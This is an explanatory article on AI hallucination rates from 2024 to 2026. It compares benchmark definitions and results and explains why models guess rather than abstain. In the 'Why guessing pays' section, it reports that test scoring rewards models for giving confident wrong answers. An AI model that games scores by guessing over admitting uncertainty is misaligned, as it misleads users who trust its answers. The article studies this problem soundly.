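# Have AI hallucination rates fallen? Benchmark evidence and user experience since 2024

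## What is a hallucination, and what does a hallucination rate count?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Plausible errors are harder to notice than garbled text, because a wrong date in a fluent sentence looks just like a right one.

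Developers report that each new model makes fewer factual errors, and many users say they rarely encounter one. Yet some tests still show errors in a large share of answers. Much of this apparent conflict arises because researchers and companies use "hallucination rate" to mean several different fractions.

### False, unsupported and invented

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

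A statement can also be a hallucination because a supplied document does not support it. Suppose a memo says only that sales rose in spring, and a model's summary of it reports a rise of 12%. That figure counts as a hallucination even if it is correct, because the memo does not contain it.

Hallucinations also include invented sources, such as articles, books or court cases that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited non-existent cases they had believed were real.

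Some researchers use other definitions. A common taxonomy, which Kalai and colleagues follow, separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is intrinsic because the word is in the prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a stricter rule, under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. A test of document summaries applies nearly the same rule, with the supplied document in place of Wikipedia, though the rule would be odd for a chatbot.

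### Answering from memory and answering with search

A language model gets its knowledge in pretraining, when developers fit it to a very large body of text. This produces a huge set of numbers, not a store of records that the model can look up. To answer from memory, the model generates a reply one word or word-fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the question and the words already produced. A fact repeated in thousands of documents strongly affects those probabilities, while an obscure person's birthday barely affects them, but the model can still produce a well-formed date when asked for that birthday.

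Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear exactly once in its training text. A second stage, post-training, then shapes how the model replies, including how often it abstains by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Models often guess instead, in part because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

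Web search changes what the model has to work with. The model writes a query, a search tool returns pages, and the text of those pages joins the question in the model's input. The birthday may now be sitting there to copy. The last step is still generation, though, so the model can rely on a bad page, misread a good one or add a detail from memory that no page contains. ChatGPT has search on by default, while many requests that developers send directly to the models do not use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests and safety, which it publishes at release.)

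### Four rates

Two of the rates suit long answers. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim.

The other two come from tests made of short questions with one right answer each. The wrong-answer share is the percentage of all questions, including those on which the model abstained, that it answered incorrectly. The conditional hallucination rate excludes the questions the model got right and is the percentage of the rest that it answered incorrectly, as opposed to partially or not at all. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, defines it as i / (p + i + a), where i counts incorrect answers, p partially correct answers and a abstentions.

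Take an invented model that faces 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and it abstains on the other 20.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 20 / (20 + 20) | 50% |
| Claim-level rate, if each answer makes one claim | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Response-level rate, counting abstentions as responses | 20 / 100 | 20% |

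Its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60%. Nothing about the model's behaviour differs from row to row.

Now suppose a successor gets 80 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 5. Its wrong-answer share falls from 20% to 15%, but its conditional rate rises from 50% to 75%. A developer could truthfully report fewer hallucinations, and a critic more. The wrong-answer share is the relevant figure for someone who asks questions of this difficulty and wants to know how often to expect a wrong answer. The conditional rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to answer correctly.

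Publications do not always make clear which fraction they mean by "hallucination rate". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In OpenAI's GPT-5 card, the SimpleQA "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions. Jackson and colleagues use the same term for the conditional rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints AA-Omniscience "hallucination rates" without giving the denominator. It places them next to figures from a document-summary test but warns that the two scales are not directly comparable. The report also interprets a lower rate as a sign that a model either has more knowledge or is better at recognising when it is unsure. Only the second interpretation fits the formula, because a model that guesses whenever it does not know, and never gives a partly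 correct answer, has a conditional rate of 100% whether it gets 10% or 90% of questions right.

### From claims to whole responses

A model can have a low claim-level rate and a much higher response-level rate, because a long answer contains many claims that could be wrong. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, shows an average of about six to eight correct claims per response, depending on the model. If a response makes seven claims, and each has a 2% chance of being false independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13%. With twenty claims, it would be 33%.

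The weak assumption is that errors are independent, since real errors cluster. They do so partly because the training text covers some topics far more than others. An answer about photosynthesis draws on facts that the text repeats many times, while an answer about a minor official in a small town may draw on facts that appear there once. One error can also lead to another, because a model that has written a false statement continues in a way that fits it. For example, a wrong birth year leads to a wrong age at graduation. Kalai and colleagues list this effect, called "snowballing", among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers had identified.

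In a hypothetical set of 100 responses with seven claims each, 90 deal with familiar topics and contain no errors, while each claim in the other 10 has a 20% chance of being false. The overall claim-level rate is still 2%, but the share of responses with an error is 10% × (1 − 0.8^7), or about 8%, compared with 13% if every claim had the same 2% chance of being false. If every claim in two responses is false and the other 98 responses contain no errors, the share is only 2%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are spread across responses.

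Converting between claim-level and response-level rates is also difficult because the two can count errors of different severity. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counts both minor and major errors in its claim-level rate on ChatGPT-like prompts, but counts a response as faulty only if it contains a major error.

### How a model grader works

Tests with thousands of answers mostly use a model grader to decide which answers are wrong. The grader is a second language model that receives each answer with a set of instructions and returns a verdict.

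For short questions, the grader compares the answer with a reference. In one SimpleQA example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds, with some hedging, that van Dijk scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for near misses such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. These answers count in the denominator of the conditional rate but not in the numerator.

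Long responses have no reference answer, so the grader has to find evidence. To test open-ended answers, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in a response, then passed them in batches of ten to another instance of o3 with a web browser. That instance could run up to three searches per claim and had to mark each claim true, false or unsure. The instructions excluded fiction and, when the tested model had worked without web access, its remarks about what the web does or does not contain.

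Any of these steps can go wrong. The grader may miss a claim or reword it into something the response didn't say, and a search may return the wrong page or nothing. OpenAI found that its grader for ChatGPT-like prompts agreed with human judges on 75% of claims. When its staff reviewed the disagreements, the grader tended to have correctly caught more errors than the humans had. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was checking a grader of its own models, and the grader and the humans still disagreed on a quarter of the claims. A grader that is equally harsh on two models can rank them correctly but still give a poor estimate of how often each is wrong.

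Even a very good grader distorts the measured error rate once real errors become rare. Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA grades by hand and disagreed with only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions as a quality check, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes. Another 28 came from faults in the test itself, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. The person was at fault in the remaining 13, which means the measured error rate was 5.6% when the person's own error rate was 1.3%.

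A hallucination rate also depends on the grader's instructions and the score cut-off. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instructs its grader, "You are NOT a harsh critic", and asks for a score from 0 to 10. Only a score below 5 counts as a hallucination. A response in the 6–7 band, "generally factual but containing some issues", passes, though a single false claim would fail it under the response-level definition.

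### What must match before two models can be compared

Two models' hallucination rates are comparable only if the tests used the same questions, tools, reasoning effort, grader and treatment of abstention.

A hallucination rate depends on the test's questions and on the tools the model can use. Test writers select difficult questions. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so the set is harder than what most people ask a chatbot. The main tool is web search, which models can't use in AA-Omniscience.

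Reasoning effort is a newer setting. OpenAI describes it in the preview card for GPT-5.6 as "the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem", and plots results there as a curve across effort levels. Companies publish scores at different effort levels for different purposes. In August 2026 OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting in use, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at the highest. The scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page are for the highest available effort unless a note says otherwise. The difference between one model's low-effort score and another's high-effort score can therefore reflect the settings as much as the models.

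How often a model abstains depends partly on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Without that instruction, the same model might guess more.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that safety benchmark results from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The safest way to compare hallucination rates is to use results from one tester who ran both models side by side.

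### The models, 2024 to 2026

The table lists release dates for the main frontier models from the three developers whose results come up most often. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (Sept) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 (Feb) |
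| Jan–June 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb), Claude 4 (May) | Gemini 2.0 (Feb), Gemini 2.5 (March) |
| July–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept), Opus 4.5 (Nov) | Gemini 3 (Nov) |
| Jan–June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) |
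| July–Dec 2026 | GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol (Sept), GPT-6.2 (Nov) | Claude Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (Sept), Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (July), Gemini 4 Argon (Sept), Carbon (Oct), Neon (Nov) |

One name can cover several models. GPT-5 launched as a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI treats the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3, so a comparison of gpt-5-thinking with GPT-4o reflects differences in both generation and type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

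Anthropic's Fable models have restricted-access counterparts called Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 routes certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 with many biology questions can therefore include some answers from Opus 4.8.

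## Did the models of 2024 and 2025 make fewer errors when answering from memory?

Newer models mostly made fewer errors on short factual questions, but the decline was uneven. When OpenAI tested its models side by side in August 2025, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 52% of the questions in SimpleQA and the new gpt-5-thinking to 40%. But o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models OpenAI released in April 2025, gave more wrong answers than their predecessor, o1. Part of the decline came from models abstaining more often, which lowers the share of wrong answers without any gain in knowledge.

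### SimpleQA and PersonQA

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA in 2024 because the leading models had become too good at older quizzes such as TriviaQA. Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked a web page supporting each answer. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV).

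The selection favoured questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, which were not used to select the questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly. It made fewer errors because it abstained on 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o abstained on 1%.

GPT-4o could probably have abstained more selectively than that. When Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times, the answers it gave most consistently were also the most often right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. But when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

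OpenAI's other test, PersonQA, consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote in April that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. Without the questions, outsiders can't check the reference answers or run the test on other companies' models.

OpenAI reports an "accuracy" and a "hallucination rate" for both SimpleQA and PersonQA. For SimpleQA, the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly, as in the GPT-5 card. For example, OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) gives a rate of 60% for the small model o1-mini, close to the 63% of all questions that Wei and colleagues had found it got wrong. PersonQA's rate probably works the same way, since it appears in the same table. If so, the remaining questions are those the model did not answer.

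The table below uses that reading. All figures are percentages of all questions, rounded, and come from OpenAI's own publications.

| Model | Published | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dec 2024 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 55 | 20 | 25 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3-mini | Jan–Feb 2025 | 22 | 15 | 64 | 15 | 80 | 5 |
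| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 78 | 19 | 3 | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| o1, later version | April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

Until February 2025, the larger models were improving on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. The reasoning model o1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o and also abstained more often. GPT-4.5, which does not reason before it answers, improved further by answering more questions correctly. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest language model and reports that on PersonQA it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than o1 had at launch, while abstaining on only about 3% of the questions. The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) show the same pattern.

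A model could also get a low rate by answering few questions. In the card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8%, the lowest in the table. The model answered only 21.7% of the questions correctly and apparently abstained on most of the others.

### The reversal of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for o1. On SimpleQA, the rates were 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini, compared with 44% for o1.

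The PersonQA comparison looks worse for o3 partly because o1 had changed since its launch in December, when its hallucination rate was 20%. OpenAI notes in the April card that its figures for live models come from their latest versions, and by then o1 was getting fewer PersonQA questions right and abstaining on more. o3's 33% is still a large increase from the original o1's 20%.

Some reports also claimed that the new models were worse than the older non-reasoning ones. NDTV's *OpenAI's Reasoning Models Are "Hallucinating" And Creators Have No Idea Why* said that both hallucinated much more often than GPT-4o. That was true of o4-mini, a small model. For o3 the PersonQA rate was 33% against GPT-4o's 30%, and on SimpleQA o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o. (The GPT-4.5 card gives GPT-4o a PersonQA rate of 52%, but both of its GPT-4o figures match those of GPT-4o-mini in other cards, so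 the column is probably mislabelled.)

### Why did o3 give more wrong answers?

OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produced more correct claims and more false ones. This fits the PersonQA results, where o3 attempted about 92% of the questions and the later o1 about 63%. o3's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. o1 presumably abstained on the questions it found hardest, so a model that also attempted those would probably get many of them wrong.

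This accounts for the rise arithmetically, but it doesn't explain why o3 abstained so much less. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed. For o4-mini, its explanation was that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

Outside researchers mostly suspected the training. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. TechSpot reported a hypothesis from Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series might amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in *Sources*, a post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, suggested that a system trained heavily on one kind of task starts to forget others. The same post describes a third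 possibility, that a model reasoning in steps can make an error at any step, and that the errors compound.

The forgetting explanation does not fit very well if the model forgets facts, because o3 got more questions right than o1 on both tests. It would fit if o3 had lost its tendency to abstain. Compounding errors may matter in long problems, but they can't be the main cause here, because o1 also reasoned in steps and gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on both tests.

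A blog post, *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, argued that OpenAI appeared to have tuned its newer models to be overconfident, so that they answered questions they did not understand. This fits o3's SimpleQA results, in which the model almost never abstained, but Chowdhury's hypothesis fits them too. The published scores can't show whether OpenAI tuned o3 to behave this way or the behavior was a side effect of training. The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe could explain how a developer might unintentionally produce such a model, but it applies equally to o1 and o3, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

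### GPT-5 without search

In August 2025 OpenAI ran SimpleQA again, without web access, on the GPT-5 models and the models they replaced. The figures are again percentages of all questions, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
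| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The two larger GPT-5 models improved modestly on their predecessors. The share of questions gpt-5-thinking answered wrongly was 6 percentage points lower than o3's. Accuracy rose by only one point, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining more often. OpenAI called this a "slight improvement", but reported much larger falls in errors for long answers and for prompts typical of ChatGPT use.

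The small model changed far more. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The drop came from abstaining, since the newer model declined to answer about half the questions and got slightly fewer right. Someone who relies on a small model without search is still better off with the newer one, because "I don't know" is usually more useful than a false name or date.

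These comparisons hold only within the August run, because OpenAI's reported rates for the same models changed between runs. The rate for o3 was 51% in April and 46% in August, and the rate for GPT-4o was 61% in December 2024 and 52% in August. Comparing gpt-5-thinking's 40% with o3's April rate would make the improvement look like 11 points instead of 6.

The same caution applies to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI tested in February. It answered 37% of questions wrong and 62.5% correctly, against 40% and 55% for gpt-5-thinking. The gap in wrong answers is too small to rank the two models across separate runs, but there is no sign that OpenAI's best result on this test improved between February and August. GPT-4.5's size is a likely reason. OpenAI described the model as very large and expensive to run, and in SimpleQA's original results, the larger models in each family generally answered more questions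 correctly than the smaller ones.

### Google and Anthropic models

By this time, SimpleQA's own faults had begun to matter. In the Google paper *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected some answers and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. Models with search tools scored almost perfectly on the new set, so it is useful only as a test of memory.

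They also favoured questions that GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage and probably exaggerates later models' lead over it. The Claude 4 models also scored significantly lower on the new set than on the original.

Google published a second test of memory, FACTS Parametric, in December 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 2,104 questions that reflect what many users want to know and can be answered from Wikipedia. They kept only questions that five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had all failed.

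The table gives results for both tests as percentages of all questions. The models had no search tools. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention figures, and for FACTS they may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified: right | Wrong | Abstained | FACTS Parametric: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
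| GPT-4o | 34 | 63 | 3 | – | – | – |
| o3 | 52 | 48 | 1 | 57 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 44 | 5 | 56 | 31 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | – | 43 | 46 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 44 | 1 | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | 76 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 16 | 65 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | – | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | 31 | 55 | 14 |

Google's models are the clearest example of growing knowledge. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and the share of wrong answers fell by the same amount, while abstentions hardly changed. Google had a large role in the measurement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, drafted the reference answers and later graded the responses. However, three human annotators checked each question and answer, and Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of graders from three companies ranked the models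 in the same order. Any bias towards Google's models would also be unlikely to explain such a large gap between two of them. Neither test includes a Google model from 2024, so neither can be used to measure Gemini's improvement since then.

The error rates of Anthropic's models fell and then rose. In 2024 Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 36.9% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 was wrong on 16% of SimpleQA Verified. Its accuracy was no higher, but it made fewer errors because it abstained on almost two-thirds of the questions. The difference between the question sets probably does not fully explain such a wide gap in abstention. On FACTS, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about half as often as Opus 4.1 and answered 55% of the questions incorrectly, up from 37%. This resembles the change from o1 to o3, except that Opus 4.5 did not get more questions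 right.

FACTS confirms that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers than o3, again mainly by abstaining. GPT-5.1 did worse than either. A difference in reasoning effort might explain some of that, but the result is a reason not to assume that a higher version number means fewer errors from memory.

### Were hallucinations "getting worse"?

The New York Times drew the broadest conclusion from the April figures, writing on 5 May 2025 that reasoning systems "are generating more errors, not fewer" (quoted in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*). According to the account on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, companies had steadily reduced errors for more than two years before the new reasoning systems reversed the trend. OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila replied that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and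 that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. Willison found the PersonQA result interesting but doubted it justified dozens of headlines.

The press correctly reported that o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than o1. The most alarming figure in the coverage, o4-mini's 79% on SimpleQA, was weaker evidence of a trend, because two months earlier OpenAI had reported 80% for o3-mini, its previous small reasoning model.

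"Getting worse" did not hold up as a forecast for reasoning models in general. By the end of 2025, gpt-5-thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, which also reason before answering, had lower wrong-answer shares than the models they replaced. Raila's reply fits the evidence better, though the higher rate for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that o3's increase was not a one-off. In both cases the newer model abstained much less often than the older one, and more than half of the additional answers were wrong.

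## Do newer models know more, or do they guess less?

Both have happened, but the balance differs between developers. In 2025, OpenAI's models improved on short factual questions mostly by declining to answer more often, while Google's improved by knowing more. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's best models knew far more than their predecessors but still guessed on most of the questions they could not answer. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models hardly guessed at all.

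### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to the way most tests award points. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives it a higher expected score even when p is small.

Kalai and colleagues use the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and about 3,640 wrong. A model that always abstains would give no wrong answers but would rank last on accuracy, because it would give no right answers either.

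A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2 points, which is a slip. The later version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has the correct figure.)

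The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it matters only if test scores influence how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. They examined ten tests that appear on prominent leaderboards or are widely used. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

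So the incentive exists, but it is much less clear how much of any particular model's guessing comes from it, since developers don't publish which scores they used to make which training choices.

Kalai and colleagues showed that accuracy scores can make a useful fix look bad. In February 2026 they had four reasoning models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the wrong-answer shares calculated from the published scores.

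| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it for all four. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

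### Telling two models to guess

Abstention makes it hard to compare what two models know, because a model may decline questions it would have got right. To address this, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini, which rarely abstains, with its successor GPT-5-mini, which abstains often. Each model answered SimpleQA once with no extra instruction and once after being told to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit.

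| Model | Instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With no instruction, GPT-5-mini gave 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the older o4-mini. When both models had to guess, the gap shrank to less than 3. GPT-5-mini knew slightly more, but nearly all of the improvement came from guessing less.

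GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on the questions it was more likely to get wrong. Without the instruction to guess, it answered about 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. The instruction added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the added answers were right. (This is approximate because the model may also have changed other answers between runs.) If it had abstained at random, the two success rates would have been about the same. Its abstentions therefore spared users many wrong answers while withholding few right ones, though larger models may differ.

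### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompts of ordinary tests, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when it is high. They tried this on the same four reasoning models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

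The proposal removed the conflict between accuracy and caution. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, comparing two answers improved every model's score at every penalty level. With no penalty, models used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

Smaller models may not use the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, though it should have increased.

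One possible reason is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold.

Training one of the models to follow thresholds did not work reliably either. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the thresholds 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%. A variant trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently but failed in the same way when Moon added that line.

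GPT-4o's abstentions seem to depend on its confidence as well as on the prompt's wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. GPT-4o abstained less often as its confidence rose, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, although the prompt named no threshold. But on SimpleQA the same model almost never abstained, and Moon cites a test in which it abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. The questions differed between these tests, but such a wide gap suggests that how a test presents abstention matters a great deal.

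A rise in abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know. The evidence is stronger if the model would have got most of the skipped questions wrong, as GPT-5-mini did.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, provides the longest record of how much different developers' models know and how often they guess. Models answer its 6,000 questions without search. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

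Jackson and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The agent revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of a particular document. The researchers aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested the questions on models from several laboratories to keep the set difficult. One question is which version of NumPy, a programming library, first allowed a certain function to accept an empty list. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and the grader's instructions are to mark "1.5" as incorrect.

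The main result is a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, equivalent to a threshold of t = 0.5, so answering raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt encourages abstaining but doesn't state the penalty.

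At launch, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, the score for answering "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions. Claude Opus 4.1 led with a net score of 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

The wrong-answer share can be calculated from the published figures in two ways. The first is to subtract the net score from accuracy. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it was wrong on 37% of all questions. The second is to multiply the share of questions a model did not answer correctly by its conditional hallucination rate. For GPT-5.5, that is 43% × 86%, which also gives 37%.

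The table shows this arithmetic for results from the first version of the test, which Jackson and colleagues used until October 2026. "Neither" combines abstentions with partly correct answers, and the words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings.

| Date | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Conditional rate (%) | Net score |
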